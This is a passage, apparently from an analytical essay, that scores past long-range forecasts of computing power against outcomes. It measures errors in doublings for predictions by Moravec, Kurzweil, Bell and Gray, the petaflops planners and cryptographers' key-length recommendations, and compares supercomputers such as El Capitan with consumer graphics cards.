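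Graphics cards did reach that speed at roughly the expected time. Nvidia's GTX Titan of 2013 cost $999 and had a 64-bit peak of about 1.3 teraflops. This is close to ASCI Red's sustained speed, but the card's own sustained speed must have been lower than its peak. AMD's Radeon VII of 2019 cost $699 and had a 64-bit peak of about 3.5 teraflops, so it needed to sustain only 39 percent of its peak to match ASCI Red. The lag was therefore between 16 and 22 years, which corresponds to a doubling time of 13 to 18 months. (The prices are for the cards alone, without the computers they plug into.)

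At 64-bit precision, AMD's Radeon HD 5870, released in 2009 for $379, had well under half of ASCI Red's speed. Its peak of 2.7 teraflops was for 32-bit numbers, and it was five times slower at 64 bits. Using the 32-bit figure would wrongly suggest that a personal computer matched ASCI Red in 2009.

A personal machine can also lose ground after catching up. Nvidia's RTX 5090 of 2025 runs 64-bit arithmetic at 1/64 of its 32-bit speed, which gives a 64-bit peak of 1.64 teraflops, less than half that of the Radeon VII. Games and AI hardly use 64-bit numbers, so card makers have little reason to devote transistors to them. All of these cards also have far less memory than ASCI Red, which had 1,212 gigabytes. The GTX Titan has 6, the Radeon VII has 16 and the RTX 5090 has 32, so a simulation that filled ASCI Red's memory would not fit on any of them.

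By 2019, home computers had caught up with the laboratory machine of 1997 but had fallen further behind the laboratories' current machines. The fastest on the list that year was Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. Its sustained speed of 148.6 petaflops was over 40,000 times the Radeon VII's peak, about twice the ratio between ASCI Red and the Gateway 22 years earlier.

### Lags on the TOP500 list

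The list gives two lags for each first-ranked machine: the number of years until its score is too low for the list, and the number of years until a personal computer reaches that score. The first lag is usually much shorter.

Dongarra, Meuer and colleagues noted in *Biannual Top-500 Computer Lists Track Changing Environments For Scientific Computing* (2001) that many laptops of the day would have made the 1993 list. The slowest machine on that list ran at 420 megaflops, and the speed required for last place had doubled every year since. At that rate, the CM-5 at Los Alamos, which led the first list at 60 gigaflops, would stay on the list for about seven years.

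Personal computers took more than twice as long to reach the CM-5's score. *Computer History* describes its author's $3,300 Mac Pro from 2009, which had a 64-bit peak of 72 gigaflops, of which his own program used 30.5. A good desktop computer therefore probably reached the CM-5's score between 2009 and 2011. A chart of Linpack speeds that Argonne National Laboratory (2026) published for a supercomputing course lists the lecturer's laptop at 426 gigaflops, seven times the speed of the CM-5.

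| First-ranked machine | Linpack speed | Score leaves the list | Personal machine matches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CM-5, 1993 | 60 gigaflops | After about 7 years | After about 16 to 18 years |
| ASCI Red, 1997 | 1.34 teraflops | After about 8 years | After 16 to 22 years |
| Roadrunner, 2008 | 1.026 petaflops | After at most 12 years | Not within 18 years |

The first two figures for leaving the list are calculated from the yearly doubling. For Roadrunner, also at Los Alamos, TOP500 (2020) reports that last place required 1.23 petaflops by June 2020. The laboratory had already switched the machine off in 2013. The RTX 5090's 64-bit peak is only about 1/600 of Roadrunner's score. Even if cards resumed doubling in 64-bit speed every two years, they would need almost 19 more years to match that score.

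Progress at the bottom of the list has slowed sharply. The Next Platform (2019) reported that growth in the speed of the last-placed machine had flattened, at first apparently because of the recession after 2007, and then failed to recover. The minimum speed needed to make the list rose from 1.32 petaflops in November 2020 to 2.857 in November 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026). That is a doubling every 5.4 years. LineShine's score is about 770 times the current minimum. LineShine would drop off the list in about ten years if the minimum doubled every year, as it used to, and in about 52 years at the recent rate.

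Turnover on the list has also slowed. The list gained 45 new systems in November 2025 and only 27 a year later, the fewest ever. If 45 machines joined every six months, each would stay for an average of 5.6 years; if 27 joined, each would stay for 9.3. *Tom's Hardware* attributes the low number to AI data centers, which now take most of the available hardware. A forecaster who used the lags of the 1990s would therefore expect today's large machines to drop off the list much too soon.

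Growth in the speed of the leading machine has slowed less. Its speed doubled about every 13 months from the CM-5 to Roadrunner and about every 20 months from Roadrunner to LineShine. *Green HPC* (2024) gives an average doubling time of 1.87 years for Linpack speeds, which is hard to reconcile with the scores at the top of the list. At that rate, the top score would have risen about 200,000-fold between 1993 and 2026, but it rose 37 million-fold.

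### El Capitan and the RTX 5090

The ten fastest machines stayed the same in the November 2026 list, with LineShine first and El Capitan second, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). El Capitan is the more natural comparison for an American forecast about a government facility, and more is public about its speed at low precision. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) lists it at 22 percent of the speed of Colossus, which belongs to the AI company xAI. This puts El Capitan at about 44 exaflops with 16-bit numbers. The following table compares it with one RTX 5090, using the manufacturers' peak figures and a doubling time of two years.

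| Measure | El Capitan | RTX 5090 | Ratio | Years to match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit speed | 2.82 exaflops | 1.64 teraflops | 1.7 million | 41 |
| 16-bit speed | 44 exaflops | 210 teraflops | 210,000 | 35 |
| Memory | 5.7 petabytes | 32 gigabytes | 180,000 | 35 |
| Memory speed | 236 petabytes per second | 1.8 terabytes per second | 130,000 | 34 |

The card compares worst in 64-bit arithmetic because its makers economized there. On the other three measures, the ratios are similar to one another and close to the ratio of prices. El Capitan cost about $600 million, or 300,000 times the card's list price.

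Comparing speeds measured at different precisions can make the gap look much smaller. El Capitan's Linpack score is only 540 times the speed Nvidia advertises for the card with 4-bit numbers. With that ratio, the formula would predict a match in 18 years instead of 41, even though the two speeds are for different kinds of arithmetic.

The 41-year estimate may also be too low, because it assumes that 64-bit speed doubles every two years, and on consumer cards that speed fell between 2019 and 2025. Ordinary processors are a better guide to 64-bit work. El Capitan's sustained speed is about 4.2 million times that of the lecturer's laptop on the Argonne chart, which gives a lag of 44 years at the same doubling time. But on many programs processors take longer than two years to double in speed, and at three years per doubling the lag would be 66 years.

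Software could shorten the wait. HPL-MxP, a variant of Linpack, does most of its arithmetic with numbers shorter than 64 bits, then corrects the result to 64-bit accuracy. El Capitan reached 16.7 exaflops this way, compared with 1.742 exaflops on ordinary Linpack (Ferreira, *AMD-Powered El Capitan Supercomputer Rips 17.41 PetaFLOPS To Stay #1 Globally*). LineShine, which has no special circuits for shorter numbers, gained only 3.6-fold, according to TOP500. A graphics card could use the same method for problems that allow it. A forecaster may therefore prefer to compare the machines on problems solved to the same accuracy, whatever the length of the numbers used, so long as both may use the best method available.

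### Why facilities pull ahead

A personal computer is limited by a household budget and the power available from a wall socket, while the owner of a facility can buy more processors and a larger electricity supply. Dongarra and colleagues found that total performance grew 1.82-fold a year in the list's early years, with a factor of 1.40 from faster processors and 1.30 from larger numbers of them. If home computers had sped up only as much as the individual processors, the gap would have doubled every 2.6 years.

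The difference is much larger for AI supercomputers. Pilz and colleagues collected data on about 500 of them from 2019 to 2025 and fitted trends to the 57 that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they started operating. They measured speed as peak performance with 16-bit numbers.

| Leading AI supercomputers | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Speed | 2.5-fold |
| Number of chips | 1.6-fold |
| Speed per chip | 1.6-fold |
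| Hardware cost | 1.9-fold |
| Electricity needed | 2.0-fold |
| Speed per watt | 1.34-fold |

Dividing the growth in speed by the growth in cost shows that speed per dollar grew about 1.3-fold a year, nearly the same rate as speed per watt. A buyer with a fixed budget and electricity supply gets only this improvement, so the speed they can buy doubles about every two and a half years. The leading facilities doubled their speed every nine months. At these rates, the ratio between the two speeds roughly doubles every year.

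Home electricity also sets a hard limit on personal computers. An ordinary American wall socket supplies at most about 1.8 kilowatts, enough for about three RTX 5090 cards with nothing left for the rest of the machine. The largest system in the data, Colossus, needed about 300 megawatts in March 2025, compared with 13 megawatts for Summit in 2019.

Facilities cannot keep growing this way for long. Pilz and colleagues extrapolate that the leading machine of June 2030 would cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts, the output of about nine nuclear reactors. They thought chip production and money could probably keep up until then, but that electricity would be difficult to secure at one site. Companies might respond by spreading a single AI training run across several sites, and an assessor would then have to decide whether those sites count as one facility. If spending stopped rising, the gap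 between home computers and facilities would stop widening but not shrink, since both would benefit from the same improvements in chips.

### When companies own the largest machines

In 2019 the leading AI supercomputers were government machines such as Summit, which scientists used for many kinds of research. By 2025 they belonged to companies. Pilz and colleagues estimate that companies' share of the total computing speed in the dataset rose from less than 40 percent to about 80 percent, while the share of governments and universities fell from about 60 percent to 15 percent. The speed of the fastest company machines grew 2.7-fold a year, compared with 1.9-fold for the fastest public ones. Colossus cost an estimated $7 billion, more than ten times as much as El Capitan.

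The data cover only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, so one more large system could change the shares noticeably. But companies probably own most of the missing machines, because governments tend to publish more about theirs, so the true shift is probably at least as large as the estimate.

Pilz and colleagues rate Colossus as equal in speed to 200,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips (200,000 H100-equivalents), which puts El Capitan at about 44,000. According to figures from the research group Epoch AI cited in ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026), the two largest company sites together had 2.1 million H100-equivalents in November 2026. The larger site must have at least half of that, so El Capitan would have at most about 4 percent of its speed. This comparison is rough because a site may house several separate systems and researchers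 convert chips to H100-equivalents in different ways.

For most of the history of computing, the most powerful computers were in large government facilities, so it hardly mattered whether a forecaster meant the best government machine or the best machine of any kind. It matters now. If the largest company site is 25 times as fast as El Capitan, a home computer needs 4.6 more doublings to match it than to match El Capitan, or about nine more years at a two-year doubling time. Scoring an old forecast against the best government machine is therefore more lenient than scoring it against the best machine of any kind. If the forecast used the government only as an example of enormous computing power, the best machine of any kind is closer to what the forecaster had in mind.

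Government agencies can also now rent company machines, so anyone forecasting "the government's computing power" has to specify whether rented capacity counts. Companies have less reason to run Linpack, which would take an expensive machine away from paying work, and some are deliberately vague about the size of their systems. As more of the largest machines go unreported, assessors will increasingly have to estimate the computing power of company sites from their electricity supply and chip purchases, much as they would for a secret government facility.

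## How past long-range forecasts of computing power turned out

Few old forecasts specify a quantity, a price and a date, so an assessor often has to score several interpretations of the same forecast. The errors below are measured in doublings, using the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of forecast to outcome. An error of +3 means that the forecast was eight times the outcome, and −3 means that it was one-eighth of the outcome. Many forecasters also predicted what computers would be able to do, such as match a human mind. Those claims need separate scores because they depend on software and guesses about the brain as well as on hardware.

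### Moravec's two forecasts of 1978

In the 1978 version of *Today's Computers*, Moravec predicted that the cost of computing would fall a hundredfold in five years and tenfold in the next five, a thousandfold drop in total by 1988. His usual trend was a tenfold drop every five years. He expected a faster drop in the first five years because cheap processors were about to reach a mass market in stoves, televisions and cars, as transistors had done with the portable radio.

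His own price chart only partly supports this. The price of a transistor fell from $10 to $1 between 1957 and 1960, and the price of computer memory fell from 1 cent to 0.1 cent per bit between 1972 and 1975. At that pace, prices fall 46-fold in five years. The price of a complete small computer fell more slowly, from $100,000 in 1962 to $10,000 in 1968 and $1,000 in 1974, or tenfold every six years.

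Computing per dollar rose about 80-fold between 1978 and 1988, based on doubling times Moravec later published. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) cites early estimates by Nordhaus that it grew by under 30 percent a year in the 1970s and about 80 percent a year from 1980, which would give an increase of up to 190-fold over the same decade. Moravec's forecast for that decade was therefore 2.4 to 3.6 doublings too high. If he had kept to his usual trend, he would have predicted a 100-fold gain and been off by less than one doubling.

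The error is much larger for the speed $1,000 would buy. Moravec started from a $1,000 machine, built from parts bought in quantity, that he considered somewhat less powerful than a PDP-10. A thousandfold gain would have brought it close to 1,000 MIPS by 1988. But Moravec (1998) recalled in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* that 1 MIPS cost about $100,000 in the early 1980s, $10,000 in the mid-1980s and $1,000 in 1990. At those prices, $1,000 bought roughly 0.4 MIPS in 1988, so the forecast was about 11 doublings too high.

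Seven or eight of those doublings were already in the starting point. The $1,000 covered a processor and memory but not a disk, screen or keyboard, and a small 16-bit machine could not do everything a PDP-10 could. By Moravec's own figures, a million dollars bought 100 times as much computing in small machines as in a large scientific computer, which was a warning sign.

He also charted several machines by computing power. The Cray-1, then one of the fastest computers, was about 100 times as powerful as a PDP-10. NASA had proposed a computer for simulating wind tunnels, which nobody had yet designed, that would be about 100 times as powerful as the Cray. Combined with his cost forecast, these comparisons imply that a $1,000 machine would be ten times as powerful as the Cray by 1988 and, after another tenfold gain, would match the NASA simulator by about 1993.

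Supercomputers reached that level in time. Cray's C90 of 1991 had a peak speed of 16 gigaflops, 100 times that of the Cray-1. Personal computers took about ten years longer. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, mentions a cluster of 1,100 dual-processor Macintoshes that cost about $6 million and ran at over 10 teraflops. Each Macintosh therefore provided about 9 gigaflops and cost about $5,500, still several times the price he had in mind.

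The same year, in *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine*, Moravec made a more cautious forecast that continued his usual trend: computing costs would fall by a factor of 10,000 in 20 years. The actual gain by 1998 was about 50,000-fold based on his later doubling times, or 67,000-fold based on the growth rates AI Impacts cites, so this forecast was about two and a half doublings too low. His other forecast, which differed by adding a temporary boom to the trend, was too high.

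Moravec's predictions of machine intelligence changed more than his hardware trend did. By his 2004 account, he thought in 1974 that an Apollo-scale project could build a computer as powerful as a brain in ten years for a few billion dollars. By the end of the 1970s he expected a supercomputer that powerful in 20 years. In the mid-1980s he predicted a $10,000 machine by 2020 or 2030, and in the 1990s a $1,000 machine by about 2030. Meanwhile, his estimate of the power required rose from one trillion operations per second to 100 trillion. The dates are hard to compare directly because both the price and the power required changed.

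### A home computer with 100 million MIPS

Moravec forecast in 1998 that home computers costing around $1,000 would reach 100 million MIPS before 2030. He reasoned that a computer needs about 1,000 MIPS to do the work of the human retina, and that the brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina.

Moravec's hardware forecast of 100 million MIPS by the end of 2029 left room for progress to slow. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, Moravec (1998) put personal computers at 10 MIPS in 1993, 30 in 1995 and over 100 in 1997, a doubling about every 14 months. Getting from 100 MIPS to 100 million takes 20 doublings, or one every 20 months over the 33 years from 1997 to the end of 2029.

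A computer on that schedule would reach about 20 million MIPS in 2026. The 16-core desktop processor used earlier to check Moravec's yearly doubling peaks at 320,000 MIPS, almost six doublings short. The RTX 5090 graphics card reaches 105 million MIPS if each of its 32-bit operations counts as an instruction, which already passes the final target. But the card alone lists for $1,999, or about $1,000 in 1998 dollars, which leaves nothing in the forecast's budget for the rest of the computer.

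Moravec also thought that a computer should have about a megabyte of memory for each MIPS, so the home computer he forecast would need 100 terabytes. The RTX 5090 has about 3,000 times less. Even if one accepts the card's peak speed, its memory is more than 11 doublings short of the forecast.

He made two shorter-range forecasts in the same paper that can already be checked. He expected chips to exceed 100,000 MIPS within about a decade. A good quad-core processor of 2008, running at 3.2 billion cycles per second with up to four instructions per cycle, peaked at 51,000 MIPS, one doubling short of his forecast. He also expected the largest supercomputers to exceed 100 million MIPS within a decade, and Roadrunner reached about ten times that in 2008.

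The forecast was nearly accurate after ten years, but processors later fell behind it. AI Impacts found from data for about 2011 to 2017 that the best 32-bit speed per dollar was on track to rise tenfold in 10 to 16 years. Moravec had expected devices that exploit the wave behavior of electrons to replace ordinary transistors and perhaps speed up progress, but they never reached the market in ordinary processors.

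None of this shows whether 100 million MIPS is enough for a humanlike robot. Kurzweil's estimate for the brain was 200 times as high, which would take another 7.6 doublings to reach. Anyone can now rent a computer that runs at 100 million MIPS, so the forecast about robots depends on whether that speed is enough and whether someone writes the programs.

### Kurzweil's computers of 2009

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 a $1,000 personal computer would perform about a trillion calculations per second and supercomputers would reach 20 petaflops, his estimate of the human brain's processing speed. He got both numbers by extending his curve of computing power.

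In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) marked the first forecast "Correct". He budgeted up to $1,000 for a computer, with $100 for a motherboard, $300 for other parts and up to $600 for a graphics card, and listed cards with peak speeds of 0.5 to 2 teraflops. He could have used a larger budget, because the original passage, as reproduced on the blog Rad Geek People's Daily, gives the price "in 1999 dollars". Raritania (2012) puts the equivalent at $1,300 in 2008.

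Whether Kurzweil's forecast was too high or too low depends on what counts as a calculation. It was 1.4 doublings too low measured against the 32-bit peak of AMD's Radeon HD 5870, which fits within Kurzweil's $600. It was almost one doubling too high measured against the same card's 64-bit peak of about half a teraflops. Without a graphics card, even the 2009 Mac Pro fell nearly four doublings short of the forecast, at two and a half times the price.

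It is fair to count graphics cards toward a forecast about calculations, since anyone could buy one and program it. But few owners of a $1,000 computer in 2009 had such a card, and most of their programs could not use it. Kurzweil's example of the PlayStation 3, which he credited with 2 trillion operations per second, is weaker because Sony's figure included graphics circuits that could not run general programs. Raritania counted the $1,000 computer among the forecasts that were at least partly right, but concluded that clear misses in other forecasts outweighed them.

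Kurzweil's supercomputer forecast, 20 petaflops by 2009, is easier to score. The fastest machine on the TOP500 list at the end of that year, Jaguar, sustained 1.76 petaflops, so the forecast was too high by a factor of 11, or 3.5 doublings. Kurzweil marked it "Essentially correct" because Roadrunner had passed 1 petaflops and IBM was already building Sequoia. Sequoia reached a peak of 20 petaflops in 2012, and China's Tianhe-2 sustained more than that in 2013. The top machine's speed was growing so fast that the error amounted to a delay of only three or four years.

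His evidence also wrongly includes Jaguar among several supercomputers that used boards like the graphics cards he had listed. Jaguar used ordinary AMD processors, and its successor, Titan, added graphics chips in 2012.

### Bell and Gray's range for 2047

Bell and Gray (1997), in *The Revolution Yet to Happen*, thought it "safe to predict" that the computers of 2047 would be at least 100,000 times as powerful as those of 1997. If growth of 60 percent a year continued, the factor would be 10 billion.

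Steady growth to the lower figure would give

100,000^(29/50) ≈ 800

by 2026, and growth of 60 percent a year would give

1.6^29 ≈ 830,000.

However, Bell and Gray did not expect growth on the lower path to be steady. In a footnote, they combined an industry roadmap's 450-fold increase in transistors by 2010 with growth of only 16 percent a year afterward. That gives an increase of about 4,800-fold by 2026.

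On Linpack, the lecturer's laptop on Argonne's 2026 chart is about 6,800 times as fast as the 1997 Gateway home computer. For graphics cards, the natural comparison is peak speed. The Gateway's peak was about 200 megaflops, while Nvidia's RTX 5060, a $299 card from 2025, has a 32-bit peak of about 19 teraflops.

| Computer in 2026 | Gain since 1997 | Error of the 800-fold figure | Error of the 830,000-fold figure |
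|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop without separate graphics card | 6,800-fold | −3.1 | +6.9 |
| Desktop with RTX 5060 | 96,000-fold | −6.9 | +3.1 |
| Desktop with RTX 5090 | 520,000-fold | −9.4 | +0.7 |

The first row would be 2,800-fold if the Gateway had run its best-optimized code. All three computers are inside the range, but this is only a modest success because the range is so wide. Its ends are more than ten doublings apart in 2026 and almost 17 in 2047. On a logarithmic scale, the middle of the range is a doubling every two years. An ordinary laptop is about two doublings below that path, and a desktop with a cheap graphics card is about two above it.

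The RTX 5090 does well partly because it is expensive. A complete computer with that card costs about as much as the $2,500 Gateway did, adjusted for inflation. The comparison is therefore fair for a fixed budget, but less so for the typical buyer, who now spends less.

Bell and Gray also estimated when computers could render film in real time. Pixar's computers had needed seven hours for each frame of *Toy Story* on a processor running at 165 MIPS. Rendering 24 frames per second would take about 605,000 times that speed, or 100 trillion operations per second, which Bell and Gray expected around 2030. They expected the 6 trillion needed for high-definition television six years earlier. Measured in 32-bit operations per second, a $999 graphics card passed 6 trillion in 2015, nine years early, and the RTX 5090 passed 100 trillion in 2025, five years early. Progress had slowed, since getting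 from the first speed to the second took ten years instead of the six Bell and Gray had allowed.

A forecast taken from the 1994 industry roadmap was that computers in 2010 would have processors running 15 billion instructions per second and memory chips holding 8 gigabytes. Ordinary desktop processors reached that speed, at least at their peak, but the largest standard memory chips of 2010 held only half a gigabyte, four doublings short of the forecast.

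### Bell's review of earlier predictions

In *The Folly of Prediction*, Burke introduces a lecture in which Bell reviewed several decades of computing predictions, including many of his own. In 1972, Bell predicted that semiconductors would improve for six more years and then level off. By his account, the number of transistors per chip was still doubling every 18 months in 1998, which made his forecast about 13 doublings too low by then. He blamed his position as an engineer, since a new product took about three years and he could not see past the next two generations.

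Bell's 1975 forecast did much better. Assuming that prices would fall 20 percent a year, he predicted that a time-shared computer with eight megabytes of memory, then priced at $1,000,000, would sell for $8,000 in 1997. Bell and Gray called the forecast accurate, but admitted that Bell had not foreseen how far mass production would cut prices. The Gateway cost $2,500 and had more than eight megabytes of memory, so his predicted price was at least three times the actual one.

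Some forecasters lacked basic information about existing technology. In 1969, a panel of experts for the Naval Supply Command predicted that punch-card readers would peak at 1,500 cards per minute in 1974, although faster ones were already on sale when the panel made its forecast. The panel also expected large memories to use magnetic cores, tiny rings that each store one bit, but semiconductor memory replaced them within a few years.

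Bell was consistently too optimistic about what computers would do. In 1960 he expected useful speech recognition by 1980, but by the late 1990s he thought it had been a 40-year problem. A forecast of computing power would not have helped him much, because he had underestimated how hard the task was. He and Gray judged that their hardware forecasts had usually been too cautious and their software forecasts too optimistic.

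Bell argued that two data points are enough to extrapolate an exponential trend, which is risky advice. He used the speed of computers since 1949 as an example and got growth of anywhere from 20 to 40 percent a year, depending on the second point. Over fifty years, those rates lead to gains of 9,100-fold and 20 million-fold, a difference of 11 doublings. More data points would show how unreliable a rate from two points can be, though they would not remove the uncertainty about the future.

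Estimates of what might be possible need even more caution. Bell quotes Nathan Myhrvold, then Microsoft's chief technology officer, who reasoned that a chip could hold 2.5 petabytes by 2010 because a laboratory cell had stored a single electron. The largest flash memory chips of that year held about 8 gigabytes, 18 doublings short of that figure. Nobody could manufacture and connect trillions of these cells on a chip.

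### The first petaflops machine

In 1994, specialists from government, industry and universities met in Pasadena, California, to study how to build a petaflops computer. They concluded that one would be feasible in about 20 years. Some follow-up studies proposed exotic hardware, including superconducting processors cooled almost to absolute zero.

The Department of Energy set itself an earlier date, 2010. Bell's lecture includes a rough calculation of how it might get there from the teraflops machines of 1997:

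100 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 1,800

A decade of Moore's law accounted for the factor of 100, and raising the budget for one machine from $100 million to $500 million accounted for the factor of 2. Combining the department's three computing centers gave a factor of three, and competition, more speculatively, gave another. Since only a thousandfold gain was needed, Bell considered the date possible in theory, but he warned that the ultimate parallel computer always seemed to stay the same distance away.

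Roadrunner passed a petaflops in 2008, two years ahead of the department's target and six years ahead of the Pasadena estimate. It was 766 times as fast as ASCI Red was 11 years earlier. A doubling every 18 months would account for a factor of 160, leaving a factor of less than five for everything else, such as more processors and a bigger budget. Roadrunner cost a little over $100 million, so the department did not need Bell's fivefold increase in spending.

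Most of Roadrunner's speed came from about 13,000 chips of a type developed for the PlayStation 3 and modified by IBM for 64-bit arithmetic. It used no superconducting processors. Bell had correctly said that success would require parts made in high volume. The Pasadena group was right that a petaflops machine was feasible, but a forecast that relied on the exotic devices would have put its arrival far too late.

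### Key lengths as forecasts

Cryptographers have to forecast computing power because a document encrypted today may need to stay secret for decades, while computers that could break the encryption keep improving. A key with n bits has 2^n possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work of trying them all. Recommending a key length therefore involves forecasting how many times computing power will double while the document must stay secret.

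In 1996, Matt Blaze, Whitfield Diffie, Ronald Rivest and four other specialists estimated how quickly different attackers could break encryption by trying every key. An individual with a $400 programmable chip would need 38 years to try every 56-bit key, the length used by DES, the American standard at the time. An intelligence agency with $300 million for custom chips would need 12 seconds. The group recommended at least 75 bits for immediate use and 90 bits for information that had to stay secret for 20 years. The 15-bit difference roughly allows for computing power doubling every 18 months, or 13.3 times in 20 years.

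The 1996 paper "Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security" estimated that $300,000 of custom chips could search all 56-bit keys in about three hours. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built such a machine for under $250,000. It found a key in 56 hours, but a full search would have taken about nine days. Per dollar, the machine was about 60 times slower than estimated, a gap of almost six doublings. Its cost also included design, circuit boards and power supplies, which an estimate based on the price per chip leaves out.

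The error was similar 20 years later. With computing power doubling every 18 months, the individual's search time would have fallen from 38 years to about 32 hours. A $600 graphics card of 2016 (about $400 in 1995 dollars) could try roughly 20 billion DES keys per second and would need about 40 days, so the forecast overestimated computing power by almost five doublings. If the gap was already that large at the start, the assumed growth rate was about right for this kind of work, and most of the error was in the estimated starting cost.

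Nobody outside the intelligence agencies can check whether the forecast was right about them. The Bitcoin network, whose computers make vast numbers of simple trial calculations on custom chips, is a rough substitute. The forecast implies that a well-funded agency could have tried about 6 × 10¹⁹ keys per second by 2016. The network was then making about 10¹⁸ trials per second, almost six doublings below the forecast, and it reached the forecast rate in 2019. A Bitcoin trial is a different calculation from testing a key, so this comparison could easily be wrong by a few doublings.

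Arjen Lenstra and Eric Verheul (2001) turned the method into a formula. They assumed that DES had been secure enough in 1982, that computing power per dollar doubled every 18 months and that attackers' budgets doubled every ten years. The required key length in year y is then

56 + (y − 1982) × (2/3 + 1/10)

bits, rounded up. It gives 72 bits for 2002, 86 for 2020 and 109 for 2050. In 2020 the Bitcoin network made about 1.2 × 10²⁰ trials per second, so it could have made 2⁸⁶ of them in about a week. The network used billions of dollars' worth of chips, and most attackers had nothing like it. But the formula was clearly not as overcautious as it might look to someone who considers only personal computers.

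Cryptographers deliberately bias these forecasts toward overestimating the attacker's computing power, because an overestimate makes encryption slightly slower, while an underestimate may expose users' secrets. An assessor who wants the most likely outcome needs to correct for this bias.

### The scores together

| Forecast | Outcome | Error in doublings | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1978: computing 1,000 times cheaper by 1988 | 80 to 190 times | +2.4 to +3.6 | Added a boom to the usual trend |
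| Same, as speed for $1,000 | About 0.4 MIPS instead of 1,000 | About +11 | Overrated the first machine |
| Moravec, 1978: 10,000 times cheaper by 1998 | 50,000 to 67,000 times | −2.4 to −2.7 | Growth sped up after 1980 |
| Moravec, 1998: on course in 2026 for 100 million MIPS | 320,000 MIPS, or 105 million with graphics card | +5.9 or −2.4 | Processors slowed, graphics cards did not |
| Kurzweil, 1999: a trillion calculations per second for $1,000 in 2009 | 72 billion, or 2.7 trillion with graphics card | +3.8 or −1.4 | Did not define a calculation |
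| Kurzweil, 1999: 20-petaflops supercomputer in 2009 | 1.76 petaflops | +3.5 | Three to four years early |
| Bell, 1972: chips level off in 1978 | Still doubling in 1998 | −13 | Looked only two products ahead |
| Pasadena study, 1994: a petaflops by 2014 | 34 petaflops | −5.1 | Bigger machines and mass-produced chips |
| Energy Department, mid-1990s: a petaflops by 2010 | 2.6 petaflops | −1.4 | Same |
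| Blaze and colleagues, 1996: keys an individual could try in 2016 | About 1/30 as many | About +5 | Starting cost too low |

Some of these forecasts were too high and others too low, so no simple correction would have improved them all. Several of the largest errors came from a wrong starting point or an undefined measure. Counting a graphics card as part of the computer changes the error in Moravec's 1998 forecast by more than eight doublings, which is more than the total error in most of the other forecasts. The forecasts also covered periods of 6 to 32 years, and an error of three doublings is much more serious over 10 years than over 30.

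### Famous forecasts, vague wording and self-grading

The average of these errors would not measure how well people forecast computing power, because most of these forecasts are well known, and people repeat the ones that were strikingly right or absurdly wrong and forget the rest. The most famous failure in Bell's lecture is the claim that there was a world market for maybe five computers. It is attributed to IBM's Thomas Watson in 1943, but historians have found no good evidence that he said it.

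A fairer sample would include every forecast in a source chosen for its date, such as the Navy panel's report or successive editions of an industry roadmap. Such sources also contain forecasts that nobody has a reason to defend or ridicule. Even then, a sample from the 1970s would cover a long period of rapid growth, when anyone who extended the trend would have done well. It would provide little evidence of how the same method performs when growth slows.

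Vague wording usually favors the forecaster. In 1999, Kurzweil predicted that three-dimensional chips would be "commonly used" in 2009. He later marked this correct because makers of image sensors and some other devices stacked their circuits. In the same assessment, he cited analysts who expected chips with a newer kind of vertical connection to make up 6 percent of the market by 2015. A reader in 1999 would probably have expected ordinary processors and memory to be three-dimensional. Kurzweil did not say what share of chips he meant, so there is no way to tell from the forecast which reading is right.

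Kurzweil sometimes graded his own forecasts generously even when their wording was clear. He had predicted that people would create most text by speaking to a computer. In 2010 he acknowledged that they did not, but he marked the forecast partially correct because good speech recognition had reached mobile phones. He also marked as correct a forecast that computers would routinely recognize their owners' faces, while noting that such systems were not yet in wide use. Both forecasts were about how many people would use a technology, but he gave himself credit because the technology existed.

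Kurzweil counted 147 predictions for 2009 and judged 115 correct and 12 essentially correct, a success rate of 86 percent. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* reports that in an earlier count for the same book, he listed 108 predictions and judged 89 entirely correct and 13 essentially correct, or 94 percent. The total depends on how one divides a paragraph into predictions, and several of them may succeed or fail together. These percentages also give a forecast about eyeglass displays the same weight as one about the speed of computers.

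Critics can be just as selective. Kurzweil complained that one commentator had listed only three accurate predictions and five false ones out of 147, and those eight are weak evidence about the other 139. Independent graders may also be biased, since a review that finds a famous forecaster wrong attracts more readers than one that finds him mostly right.

Bell's habit of betting on his forecasts avoids some of these problems. He bet Nicholas Negroponte of MIT $1,000 that the web would not have a billion users by the end of 2000, and the number of internet users did not reach a billion until about 2005. A bet gives both people a reason to agree in advance on a number, a date and a definition, and neither can judge the result alone.
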